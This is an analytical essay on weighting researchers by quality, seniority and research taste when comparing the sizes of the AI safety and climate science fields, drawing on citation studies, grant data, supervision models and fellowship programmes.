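Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), tried to separate luck from ability in the careers of the physicists behind Daniel and Todd's figures for science. They measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years and found that each physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their publications. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won his for work he published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most of the physicists published their most cited paper in the first twenty years of their careers, but this reflects how many papers they wrote each year. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers and left the dates alone, the pattern stayed the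 same.

So physicists don't seem to write better-cited papers as they gain experience. The simplest explanation would be that citations are pure luck, with every paper drawing from the same distribution whoever writes it. Sinatra and colleagues tried this model and rejected it. It could not reproduce the way the citations of a physicist's best paper rise with the number of papers she writes, or with how well cited the others are. They replaced it with

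impact = s × p,

where s is a personal factor that stays constant through a career and p is a random draw, made afresh for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. (They write the personal factor as Q.) Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The estimated variance of log s is 0.21 and that of log p is 0.93, so luck accounts for 0.93/1.14, or 82%, of the variance in the log citations of a single paper.

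Luck matters far less over a whole career, because good and bad draws average out. Across physicists, the log of the number of papers has a variance of 0.33 and a covariance of 0.09 with log s. Without luck, the variance of log career citations would be roughly 0.21 + 0.33 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.72. Luck adds only about 0.05 for someone with 28 papers, the typical number in the model. The total of 0.77 corresponds to σ = 0.88 and a top 1% share of about 7%, which is what Daniel and Todd found. Luck therefore explains about 7% of the variance in career totals, compared with 82% for one paper. Correcting for luck hardly changes the σ of 0.9 for researchers with long records, but the correction matters a lot for people with two or three papers.

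The personal factor, s, looks stable. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately from the first and second halves of the work of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. For 95% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. They also report that the error in the estimate falls below 10% after 20 papers. Their variances imply an error of about 22% (√(0.93/20) ≈ 0.22 on a log scale), so they presumably define error differently, and the larger figure is safer to use.

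The share of luck also depends on the population. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the same model to film, music, books and science, including 1.2 million scientists in 14 fields. Luck's share of the variance for a single paper ranged from 52% in theoretical computer science to 56% in astronomy. That is well below the 82% for physicists who publish steadily for twenty years, probably because those physicists vary less in ability than scientists in general, so luck accounts for more of the variation among them. It is a bit suspicious that fields as different as hip-hop (51%) and astronomy come out so close. The differences between sciences are also too small to justify treating AI safety and climate science differently.

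A separate test leaves little doubt that something other than chance affects citations. *Quality versus quantity in scientific impact* (Kaur, Ferrara and colleagues, 2014) compared the h-indexes of almost a million authors with those of artificial copies, 1,000 for each author. Each copy had the same number of papers as the author, in the same years and disciplines, but the citations of each paper came from a randomly chosen paper of that year and discipline. If citations were luck, about 2% of authors would be more than two standard deviations above the average of their copies, and about 2% would be as far below. In fact, 23% were above and 11% below. Name confusion explains a few of the low scores. For example, the physicist Samuel Ting scored badly because most of the 655 papers under his name belonged to other people called Ting. But such errors can't explain so many authors at both ends.

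Both methods find differences between researchers that persist from paper to paper, but neither identifies their cause. Sinatra and colleagues say that the effects of education, institution, gender and the size of the research community on the personal factor remain unknown, and that the model would be mathematically the same if the factor reflected any of these. Their sample also leaves out everyone who quit early. Someone whose luck lasted a whole career, for example because they got the right first job, would appear to have a high s.

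### Money, staff and cumulative advantage

The number of papers varies more among the physicists than the personal factor does, and help from others affects it more than any other part of the record. Suppose a professor writes two papers a year by herself and has ten funded students and postdocs who each write one paper a year with her name on it. She has 12 papers a year, six times as many as an equally able colleague without a group. Elite universities can usually pay for more students and postdocs, so their professors will look more productive even if they are no better.

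In a headcount, this is partly double counting. If the count includes the ten assistants, who are researchers too, it already gives them weights, and crediting the professor with all 12 papers counts their work again. Dividing credit for each paper among its authors removes most of the problem, but it also leaves out whatever she did to make the assistants better. That spillover needs a separate estimate.

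Grants are better studied because funders create something close to an experiment. A funder ranks applications and funds them in order until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical, so if their careers later diverge, the grant is the likely cause.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this design on Dutch early-career grants. The "Matthew effect" is the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the tendency of recognition to go to those who already have it. Over the next eight years, narrow winners received more than twice as much funding as narrow losers. According to Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*, they were also 1.5 times as likely to have become full professors. Part of the reason was that winners were 1.5 times as likely to enter later competitions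 (60% compared with 40% of losers). Reviewers also rated previous winners more favourably.

A much larger replication found a weaker effect. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of winners and 15% of losers won a later grant. Among the 1,699 closest to the cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%. So only about a quarter of the 11-point gap seems to come from the first grant, and the rest from earlier differences between the applicants. Here too, the effect arose mainly because winners were more likely to apply again. The papers that narrow winners and narrow losers wrote after the decision were about equally well cited for their field.

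This last result is useful for setting weights because it suggests that a marginal grant leads to more grants, and perhaps more papers, without raising the citations per paper. If so, citations per paper are a better measure of a researcher's skill than total citations. However, the evidence covers only the effect of one marginal grant, not the effect of having a large laboratory for thirty years.

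(An earlier study had found that narrow losers who tried again went on to write better-cited papers than narrow winners, which people took as evidence that failure makes scientists stronger. The replication points to selection instead. If losers reapply only when their work is going well, those who reapply will look better than the winners, who reapply regardless. One of its peer reviewers noted that the effect seemed to come from just one of the six funders.)

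Training at an elite institution has a larger measured effect. In *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026) followed applicants to MIT's economics PhD programme, including those who studied elsewhere. They compared graduates whom MIT's admissions committee had ranked similarly and who had applied to similar sets of schools. Graduates of the top eight schools produced 60 to 75% more impact-adjusted publications than comparable graduates of other American schools. With a σ of 0.9, that is about the gap between the median researcher and one at the 70th to 73rd percentile.

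It isn't obvious that a quality weight should exclude this advantage. If the elite schools taught their students to do better research, the students are better researchers and should keep the weight, but if the schools mainly got them better jobs with lighter teaching, the advantage is a resource. Angrist and his co-authors found that connections to journal editors and the influence of fellow students did not appear to explain the advantage, which leaves both possibilities open. When estimating the newcomer's marginal value, it is sensible to ask where the newcomer will train and work rather than assume they will have the resources of the field's leading researchers.

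### Credit among similar papers

Citations measure use, and researchers who could cite any of several similar papers usually cite the one they have heard of. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) describes a simple model of how this happens. A scientist writing an article picks a few papers at random, cites them, and copies some of their references. A paper that already has many citations appears in many reference lists, so scientists copy it more often.

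Citation counts can become very unequal even when papers are equally good, because papers that are already cited attract more citations. In a simple model, two papers report the same result and start with one citation each. Every later author cites one of them, with a probability proportional to the citations it already has. The first paper's eventual share of the citations is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so there is a 20% chance that one paper ends up with at least nine times as many citations as the other. With five identical papers, the most cited gets 46% of the citations on average and the least cited gets 4%.

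A thousandfold citation gap between two identical papers would still be rare in this model, at about 1 in 500. It becomes likely if readers favour the better-known paper more than proportionally, or if a modest real difference decides which paper becomes known. One way to describe this is to make citations proportional to contribution raised to the power β. When β is 3, a paper that contributes ten times as much gets a thousand times the citations. On a log scale, the spread in contribution is the spread in citations divided by β, so if β is 1.5, a σ of 0.9 for citations implies a σ of 0.6 for contribution. There seems to be no good estimate of β. It could be below 1 for some kinds of work, because people eventually stop citing the source of an idea that everyone uses.

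*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* goes further and argues that an upgraded version of the copying model can produce the patterns that Sinatra and colleagues attribute to a personal factor, though it acknowledges that the original version can't. This makes a stable citation record weaker evidence of stable ability than it appears, since being well known is stable too. But fitting the same facts doesn't make the copying model the more plausible explanation, and it seems hard to believe that physicists do not differ in ability at all.

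### What someone else would have found

Even when credit goes to the right researcher, it can overstate what the field would have lost without them. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz fought over who invented calculus, which suggests that mathematics would still have had it if either man had never worked on it. A researcher's counterfactual contribution is mostly how much sooner a discovery arrives because of them. If a result stays useful for 20 years and a rival would have published it three months later, the winner has contributed 0.25/20, or about 1%, of its value, but may well get nearly all the citations.

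Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, cite a 1974 survey in which nearly two-thirds of scientists said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers so far. If the typical respondent had written between 10 and 30 papers, that implies a roughly 3 to 10% chance of being beaten on any one paper.

Hill and Stein's own data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which shows when two teams were working on the same protein at once. They predicted each protein's potential from what was known beforehand, such as its type and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, which implies an increase from about 7% to about 11%. Teams finished the high-potential structures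 more than two months sooner, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein think competition causes the loss of quality. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups whose job was to deposit many structures and who cared less about publishing first. The winner of a race gave the field a worse structure a little earlier. Later teams usually redid the poor structures, at about $120,000 each, which eventually restored most of the lost quality.

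Because races are more common on important problems, citations should overstate counterfactual contribution most for the most cited work. This would make true contributions less heavy-tailed than citations. The effect is modest if only direct races count, since about 89% of high-potential structures were not in one. But a problem that only one team is working on this year may attract another next year, and the database doesn't show how long the field would have waited for a second solution. That wait will vary by subject, and is likely to be shorter when many capable people are working on similar questions. A researcher who had an idea that nobody else was close to having should get nearly full credit for it.

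### How well anyone can predict research success

Weights for past work require only fair accounting, but weights for next year's work, or for someone a funder is considering hiring, require prediction. The evidence on how well future output can be predicted is mixed.

Angrist and his co-authors call the MIT committee's rankings "a remarkably strong predictor of long-run research success". According to the study's *Data Appendix* (2026), one or two professors first read each application and usually graded it on a 12-point scale, and stronger applications got extra readers. The sample has 3,766 applicants from 16 years between 1996 and 2019. In most years, it consists of the 190 to 200 applicants the committee rated highest. The outcome measure divides each article among its authors and weights it by how often the leading economics journals cite the journal it appeared in. This avoids some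 of the problems with raw citations, but it gives a weak article in a famous journal as much credit as a strong one in the same journal.

An older study is less encouraging. Marginal Revolution's *Does graduate school performance predict job placement?* (2007) quotes Susan Athey and four co-authors, who found that a committee's evaluations predicted first-year grades and completion of the PhD but not students' jobs. First-year grades in microeconomics and macroeconomics did predict jobs. These findings are compatible with the MIT result because Athey's team studied enrolled students, while the MIT data include applicants whom the committee turned down. A committee's ranking is bound to predict less among people it has already selected than among everyone it considered.

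Selection that predicts research output well on average still leaves much of it unpredicted. Half of the PhDs from elite economics programmes such as MIT, Harvard and Stanford publish next to nothing in the six years after they graduate, and only 10% publish more than a paper or two, according to CEPR's *Do superstar advisors create star students?*, an interview about related research by Angrist and Diederichs. The best-informed committees in the subject had picked these people from a large pool. An employer who hires from the same programmes should also expect skewed output, and will not know beforehand who will be in the top tenth.

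Past publications are the other obvious predictor. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026), in *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, tested this predictor on researchers in Ireland from 2022 to 2025. They took about 10,000 papers a year with an Irish first or corresponding author and kept those in the top 10% by citations in at least one of about 330 subject categories. About a quarter of all papers qualified, because most journals belong to several categories. A researcher's score for a year was their number of qualifying papers, with a paper counted as a fraction if it qualified in only some of its categories.

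A single top paper was a weak predictor of later ones. Of the researchers with a score of exactly 1 in 2022 who were still publishing in Ireland in 2025, 32% had a top paper that year. Top papers in several years were a better predictor. Among researchers with a top paper in one of the three years from 2022 to 2024, 36% had another in 2025, compared with 48% of those with top papers in two of the years and 66% of those with top papers in all three. This is what the model of Sinatra and colleagues would predict, since luck may explain one success but is unlikely to explain three.

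Even researchers with more than four top papers in a year scored lower the next year. Their median score fell from 5 to 2.0 for the 2022 group, 3.0 for the 2023 group and 3.5 for the 2024 group, or 40 to 70% of the original score. Persistence on this measure partly reflects persistent resources, because every Irish co-author gets full credit for a paper and the head of a big group will appear on many papers every year.

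Sajindra and Ó Colgáin then looked up 352 winners of Ireland's main open research grants and 110 winners of grants from the European Research Council (ERC), all chosen by peer review. The median winner of an Irish grant had no top paper in any of the four years. The median for winners of the ERC's early- and mid-career grants was zero or close to it, and only winners of its advanced grants did clearly better. They conclude that peer review and citations identify substantially different people.

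The high-scoring groups look better than the grant winners partly because they were chosen with the same measure used to judge them, so the comparison doesn't show that peer review picks worse people. Thirty-six per cent of the active Irish grant winners had a top paper in 2025, the same share as among researchers who had appeared once in the previous three years. Some of the grants date from 2024 and 2025, too recent to have produced many papers. The study also doesn't report how the average Irish researcher scored, so we can't tell whether the panels had any skill. The safer conclusion is that a grant award and a publication record contain different information, so a quality weight based on only one of them should stay closer to the average.

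### Shrinking a weight towards the field average

How much closer follows from the model of Sinatra and colleagues. Suppose someone has n papers, and let g be their typical citations divided by those of the average researcher in the field. Here "typical" means the geometric mean, which one very successful paper can't dominate. On a log scale, g is the personal factor plus the average of n lucky or unlucky draws. The variance of that average is the luck variance divided by n. The best estimate of the personal factor, relative to the field, is then

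weight = gʳ, with r = n/(n + k),

where k is the luck variance divided by the variance of the personal factor. For the career physicists, k is 0.93/0.21, or 4.4. For the broader populations that Janosov and colleagues studied it is about 1.1. An exponent of 0 gives everyone the average weight of 1, and an exponent of 1 takes the record at face value.

The table applies the rule to a researcher whose papers typically get four times as many citations as the field's.

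| Papers | r, career researchers (k = 4.4) | Weight | r, everyone who publishes (k = 1.1) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 2.1 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 3.1 | 0.95 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 3.6 | 0.98 | 3.9 |

The left-hand columns fit the AI safety count better, and the right-hand columns are probably closer for the climate count, which has many one-time authors. For either field, it would be better to estimate r directly as the slope from regressing the log of researchers' later output on the log of their earlier output, using two periods that don't overlap. Ten-year citation counts are not available for most AI safety papers, but a paper's rank among those of the same year and subject, as in the Irish study, is a workable substitute.

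The rule removes only luck. Estimating what a person would contribute with ordinary resources requires a second exponent, m, for the share of the lasting differences that is due to the person. A value of 0.5 seems reasonable, because Bertolotti and colleagues found that productivity explains about half the variance in output among professors. The researcher with five papers then goes from 4 to 2.1 after the correction for luck, and to about 1.4 after the one for resources. An estimate of total effort should use 2.1.

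The same reasoning gives a smaller spread for the field as a whole. If half the variance in log output is due to the researchers themselves, σ falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × √0.5, or 0.64. The top 1% would then produce about 4.6% of the total instead of 7.6%, and the median researcher would produce 82% of the mean instead of 67%. This matters for the neglectedness argument because a newcomer of median ability is closer to the average than the citation figures suggest. A β above 1 would narrow the gap further.

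Shrinking the weights lowers their average, so they then need to be multiplied by a constant to restore it. Because luck mostly cancels out in a large field, correcting for it should change how the weight is divided among researchers but not the field's total. Each researcher's weight should also move towards the average for similar people. An AI safety researcher with two papers has an r of only 0.31, so her weight will depend mostly on that average. If she came through a selection process with a record of picking productive people, the average should be that of its previous picks.

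## Weighting researchers by seniority

A researcher with few papers gets a quality weight close to the average for similar researchers, and the obvious group to use is those at the same career stage. It is harder than it seems to judge whether senior researchers should get a higher average than junior ones, because the people still doing research after 20 years are a small and unusual fraction of those who started.

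### Research quality over a career

Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023), in *Publish or Perish*, studied 5.6 million biomedical articles from 1980 to 2009. In biomedicine, the first author is usually the student or postdoc who did the work, and the last author runs the laboratory. Yu and her co-authors measured experience as years since first publication. They made each comparison both between different people at different career stages and between earlier and later work by the same author in the same role.

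Citations per article differed little between researchers with different amounts of experience. The average article had 29.5 citations. Articles whose last author had 11 to 15 years of experience had the most, about 2 more than those whose last author had 1 to 5 years and nearly 4 more than those whose last author had over 30. Within one person's career, though, citations per article fell steadily. Last authors got 14 more per article with 1 to 5 years of experience than with over 30, and first authors got 19 more at the very start than with over 30.

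These results fit together because weaker researchers leave. Yu and colleagues use "ability" to mean the lasting difference between authors after adjusting for experience. Average ability was worth −8 citations per article among last authors with 1 to 5 years of experience, and +3 among those still publishing at the end of a career. Selection therefore adds about 11 citations per article, which nearly offsets the 14 lost with experience. As a result, the average senior researcher is more able than the average newcomer but writes articles that are cited about as often.

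In the university press release *Mapping Innovation, Output in the Publishing Life Cycle*, Parker (2022) overstates the decline by writing that a typical researcher's late articles are cited one-half to two-thirds less often than their early ones. The study's figures of 48% and 65% give the decline as a percentage of the average article's citations. Early articles are cited more than average, so the percentage fall from early to late is smaller.

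There are better reasons to doubt the size of the decline. Within one career, experience and calendar year rise together, so nobody can separate the effects of ageing from changes in the field without an assumption. Yu and colleagues first removed the average for each year and subfield, and they acknowledge that this may attribute some of the effect of age to time. "Ability" also includes anything else that lasts, such as a good laboratory. The physicists in Sinatra's study showed no decline, although part of the conflict between the two findings disappears when only the best work is counted. In the biomedical data, citations to a researcher's best paper in each five-year period stay fairly flat for most of the career and fall near the end.

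Citations may also miss what young researchers are good at. Cui and colleagues reported in *Science* in May 2026 that older scientists produce fewer disruptive ideas, according to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site. The usual index counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) disputes one of Cui's causal claims, that ending mandatory retirement in the United States in 1994 made American scientists cite older work. The average age of references had already been rising for a century by then.

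*Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging* (Deng, Yang et al., 2026) measures how often scientists write papers that displace earlier work and are not soon displaced themselves. The chance of writing one rose from about 1% at the start of a career to 2.2% by year 40. Reputation may explain some of the rise, because equally disruptive papers got more citations when their authors were more senior. In computer science and mathematics, however, the chance fell with career age. That may be only a weak reason to give seniority less weight in AI safety than in climate science, because the sample contains only people with careers of more than 40 years. Its computer scientists started before the mid-1980s, and their careers may be a poor guide to machine learning today.

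### The output of group leaders

If senior researchers' papers are about as good as everyone else's, a higher weight is justified only if they produce more. Yu and colleagues found that an individual researcher's output peaks 21 to 25 years into their career, at about 1.7 more papers per five-year period than at the start. Many of those papers are written with trainees, so the counts don't show who did the work.

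Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, come closer to an answer. They asked the heads of 398 biology groups in the United Kingdom how many people worked with them, and counted the papers each head had published over the previous five years. The average group had 7.3 members: the leader, 3.0 PhD students, 2.1 postdocs and 1.2 technicians and assistants. The number of papers was roughly

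10.1 + 1.9x,

where x is the number of people other than the leader. If the 10.1 papers are the leader's own contribution, one leader counts for about five other members. Postdocs contributed more than students. In a group of average size, the fitted slopes imply about 2.8 papers per postdoc over five years and 1.3 per PhD student, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. A leader would then count for 3.6 postdocs or nearly 8 students.

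These ratios are probably too high. Cook and her co-authors had each group's size for only one day but counted papers from five years, and that mismatch flattens the slope and inflates the 10.1. They also missed any paper that a member wrote without the leader. The papers had 9.3 authors on average, and the leader was first or last author on only about half of them, so outsiders did much of the work on the rest.

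The ratios also reflect selection. Cook and colleagues note that only about 3.5% of British science PhDs get a permanent academic post, so leaders would probably have produced more than their classmates at any age, and promoting a postdoc will not triple her output. This doesn't matter for a headcount, which only has to reflect what the people in the field produce. If a trained researcher who can work independently counts as 1, a weight of 3 for a senior researcher seems reasonable. A first-year trainee might count as 0.4, a little below the ratio of student to postdoc output in the biology groups.

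### The burden of knowledge in young and mature fields

Seniority should be worth more in fields where there is more to learn. Jones (2009) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything. Suppose that reaching the frontier takes time equal to a field's depth multiplied by the breadth a student wants to cover. If the depth doubles, she can study for twice as long, which delays her first contribution, or cover half the breadth, which makes her more dependent on collaborators.

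This argument seems to imply that newcomers to climate science should start contributing later than newcomers to AI safety, but Jones's data on inventors support only part of it. Over time, inventors became older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. When Jones compared fields at one time, inventors in deeper fields were more specialised and more likely to work in teams, but to his surprise, age at first invention hardly varied. A climate newcomer may therefore contribute as early as an AI safety newcomer, but on a narrower question and with more collaborators.

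Great discoveries show a similar pattern. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, found that the age at which Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work varied much more over time than across fields. The clearest shift was in physics, around the arrival of quantum mechanics. According to an article from the Kellogg School of Management (2011), Weinberg's explanation is that important physics papers of the early twentieth century cited mostly recent work, so older physicists gained little from knowing the older literature. Scientists have since tended to make major contributions later in life, but Jones and Weinberg think another revolution could make top contributors younger again, according to Scientific American.

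As in early quantum physics, most of the literature in AI safety is recent, and a newcomer can read the important parts quickly. The comparison is imperfect because quantum mechanics overturned an old field, and its young founders had already learned a lot of physics. AI safety researchers similarly need to know machine learning, which has a large and fast-growing literature.

The two fields also have different career structures. In a field that grows by a fraction g each year and loses nobody, the share of people who joined in the last three years is 1 − (1 + g)⁻³. For technical AI safety, McAleese's growth rate of 21% gives a share of 44%. The climate literature has grown by about 7% a year, and if the number of climate researchers has grown as fast, their share is 18%. Departures raise both figures, because new people have to replace those who leave. Many climate scientists have 30 years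 of experience in their field. If AI safety had only a few dozen full-time people in 2017, at most a few per cent of today's 1,100 can have eight years of full-time experience in it.

Direct evidence on careers in climate science is thin. The closest is an older study of earth scientists and physicists, which Yu and colleagues cite. In that study, the number of papers earth scientists wrote rose and then fell with age, as in biomedicine, so there is no strong reason to weight senior climate researchers differently from senior biologists.

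Even a large difference in the share of senior researchers would change the comparison only moderately. If senior researchers count as 3 and everyone else averages 0.7, a field that is 10% senior has an average weight of 0.93, and a field that is 25% senior has an average weight of 1.28, which is 37% higher. If climate science is the field with the larger senior share, the ratio of 130 climate researchers per technical AI safety researcher would rise to about 180. Choosing whether to count names or FTEs changes the comparison more than this.

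### Supervision as a cost and an investment

A trainee adds some research and takes time from somebody more productive. Suppose a senior researcher would have an output of 3 if she spent all her time on research, and each first-year trainee produces 0.4 and takes 15% of her hours, or six hours of a 40-hour week. She gives up her least valuable research first, so her own output falls slowly to begin with and then faster. If it is proportional to the square root of the time she has left, total output with n trainees is

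3√(1 − 0.15n) + 0.4n.

With no trainees the total is 3.00, and with one it is 3.17. With four it reaches 3.50. The fifth trainee adds almost nothing, and the sixth lowers the total to 3.35. The limit is therefore five trainees per supervisor. More generally, if the senior's full-time output is S, each trainee produces j and takes a share h of her hours, output peaks at

n = [1 − (Sh/2j)²]/h.

The limit depends heavily on the inputs. The table holds the trainee's output at 0.4 and lists the number of trainees beyond which adding another lowers current output.

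| Share of the senior's hours per trainee | Limit if the senior's full-time output is 3 | Limit if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 6 |
| 15% | 5 | 1 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |

So the most productive researchers should supervise the fewest people, unless they also make their trainees much better. A model by Yu and colleagues has no limit on how many people a senior scientist should supervise. The seniors in the model do no research of their own and divide their effort among the papers of junior co-authors. Adding a junior always raises total output, because the new paper adds more than the other papers lose. The limit in the example comes entirely from the research that the senior gives up, so it doesn't apply to full-time research managers.

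Trainees make up for the lost output later. Suppose that in the second year each trainee produces 0.8 and needs only 5% of the senior's hours. The sixth trainee lowers the group's output by 0.15 in the first year and raises it by about 0.7 in the second, which recovers the loss in under three months. Taking her on is worthwhile even if she has only a one-in-four chance of staying. A supervisor who cares only about this year's results should stop at five trainees, but one who is building a field should take more, until she runs out of hours or the trainees get too little attention to improve.

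Supervising trainees takes time from senior researchers' own work, so a headcount that ignores supervision overstates total output. The senior and her five trainees together produce 3.5, hardly more than the 3 she would produce alone. Counting her at 3 and each trainee at 0.4 gives a total of 5.0, which is 43% too high. Her weight should be her output while supervising, or the trainees' weights should be reduced to account for the time they take.

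### Fellows and senior hires in AI safety

New researchers often enter technical AI safety through a fellowship, a short programme in which they do a project under a mentor. Fellowships will graduate an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, three to four times the 600 technical FTEs in the working count. If a typical fellowship lasts 12 weeks, that is only 460 to 580 person-years of work. At a weight of 0.4, the fellows would add about 180 to 230 to the count, before subtracting their mentors' time. Someone who completes two fellowships also counts as two graduates.

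Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Their fellows shouldn't be treated as the best 3% of the people who want to work on AI safety, because applicants often try several programmes and the assessments predict performance only moderately well. Suppose an assessment has a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of later output, and the lognormal spread among applicants is 0.64, the figure for differences due to the researchers themselves. The typical person in the top 3% on that assessment would then be about twice as productive as the typical applicant. With a perfect assessment, the ratio would be more than four.

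Fellowship mentoring takes little senior time. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025, and its fellows get about one to two hours of individual mentoring a week, according to Longterm Wiki. Over 12 weeks, that is 12 to 24 hours each. At that rate, mentoring all of the year's fellows would take 24,000 to 60,000 hours, or roughly 13 to 33 FTEs. Choosing them might take nearly as much time. An acceptance rate of 3% means 33 applications per place, and reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes 11 hours.

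The shortage of supervisors affects fellows when they look for jobs. MATS Research, which runs the programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Employers said they had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, even where they had money to hire. They therefore looked for people who could work with little supervision, and relied on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. Some also thought three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently or did well only under close supervision. A fellow's first paper is therefore even weaker evidence of ability than usual, because some of its quality may be due to the mentor.

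The supervision example gives a rough idea of how many newcomers the field can absorb. If a fifth of the 600 technical researchers can supervise, and each takes five first-year trainees, the field has room for 600 trainees, or between a quarter and a third of the year's fellows. The true number is lower, because existing trainees need some of the same hours. About 80% of MATS fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. The same rate across all fellowships would bring in 1,600 to 2,000 people a year, far more than these supervisors could handle. Most of the new fellows will presumably go elsewhere, wait, or work without much guidance.

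None of this evidence quantifies how much more a senior hire is worth. MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, and the report doesn't assign relative values to senior and junior hires. The earlier *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, published in May 2024 and based on 31 interviews, reported high demand at the large AI companies for experienced experimental researchers with machine learning backgrounds. No recent survey seems to have measured how many junior hires employers would exchange for a senior one.

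The answer would vary between employers anyway. In the supervision example, a senior with five trainees gains nothing from a sixth this year, while adding a second senior to take half the trainees would raise total output from 3.5 to 6.7. The gap between the two hires would be much smaller at an organisation with plenty of supervisors and few assistants. Employers' current preference for senior people is good evidence that supervisors are scarce, which affects the value of the next researcher hired, but it doesn't justify raising the weight of every senior researcher already in the field.

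AI tools may be widening the gap between junior and senior researchers. Employers told MATS Research that senior engineers got far more out of AI coding tools because they noticed bad designs that junior engineers accepted. The employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with judgement gained from experience. Those interviews are a year old and the tools have improved a lot since, so a trainee weight of 0.4 could be out of date. It could be too high if AI does the tasks that trainees used to do, or too low if a trainee with good tools now needs less of her supervisor's time.

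### Whether seniority in machine learning carries over

Almost nobody has spent long in AI safety, so many of its senior researchers became senior in other fields, mostly machine learning. People in AI safety disagree about how much that experience is worth. Some point out that universities have many experienced researchers who know how to run projects and train students, and that AI safety organisations lack such people. Others reply that a professor who has thought little about advanced AI may have nothing useful to tell a student about making it safe. They think work done for other reasons rarely solves the central problems in AI safety, however good the researcher is.

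They disagree partly because they have different kinds of work in mind. Making a model robust to unfamiliar inputs, or teaching it a goal that nobody can write down exactly, is both ordinary machine learning and safety research, so experience with one should help with the other. MATS Research found that when large AI companies need people to put safety methods into their products, they mostly use engineers they already employ, because the work requires years of experience with large software systems. Experience probably carries over less well to deciding which risks matter or what a new research agenda should be.

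One way to set the weight is to start a senior newcomer from machine learning at the trainee's 0.4 and add the share t of her experience that carries over:

weight = 0.4 + 2.6t.

If none of her experience carries over, she counts as a first-year trainee, and if all of it does, her weight is 3. If half carries over (t = 0.5), her weight is 1.7. She matches a trained AI safety researcher once t reaches about 0.23, which seems easy to reach in experimental work but hard in research on questions never studied in machine learning.

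## Weighting researchers by research taste

Research taste is the ability to choose questions and approaches that turn out to be worth pursuing. A senior researcher who moves from machine learning to AI safety keeps her technical experience, but she may not know which safety questions are worth her time. A year of well-run research on a worthless question adds nothing to a field, so taste could in principle matter more than any other part of a quality weight, though it is also the hardest part to measure.

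### How researchers describe taste

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic known for his work on interpretability, distinguishes taste, which is picking good problems and good ways to attack them, from technique, which is carrying out the work, such as training models and writing code in machine learning. He thinks taste is probably harder to develop. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses the word more broadly, for the intuitions and judgement behind every open-ended decision in a project. He compares acquiring taste to training a neural network, which performs poorly at first and needs a lot of varied data. If he is right, taste should develop slowly in fields with long projects, because someone whose projects take two years each sees about ten outcomes in a twenty-year career.

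Taste also differs from speed. A researcher who finishes two average projects a year could double the value of their output by finishing four, or by choosing two that are each twice as valuable, but their paper count would rise only in the first case.

Reputation is harder to separate from taste, because other people may take up a topic just because a well-known researcher works on it, and her work will then be cited whether or not the topic deserved the attention. A run of successful projects that few others believed in at the start would be better evidence of taste, but hardly anyone in a young field has worked in it long enough to have such a record.

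### Choosing one project out of ten

Suppose a researcher has ten possible projects and picks the one that looks best to her. The logarithms of the projects' true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and her judgement of them has a correlation of r with the truth. (Neither letter means what it did in the formulas for luck.) The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the project she picks looks 1.54 standard deviations better than the average one. Only a fraction r of this apparent advantage is real. The typical gain over a random pick is therefore

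gain = exp(1.54 · r · s),

where "typical" means the geometric mean.

| Spread of project values (s) | Gain with r = 0.2 | Gain with r = 0.6 | Advantage of the better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 3.4 |

With s = 1, raising r from 0.2 to 0.6 nearly doubles the value of what she works on, even if she works no harder or faster. Using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean makes the gains slightly smaller, about 1.3 at r = 0.2 and 2.2 at r = 0.6. Having more candidate projects helps a good judge much more than a poor one. Going from ten to a hundred multiplies the gain by 1.8 when r is 0.6, but by only 1.2 when r is 0.2.

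A project also involves more than one choice. If she chooses a question and then an approach, and approaches vary as much as questions do, the better judge's advantage applies twice and rises from 1.9 to about 3.4.

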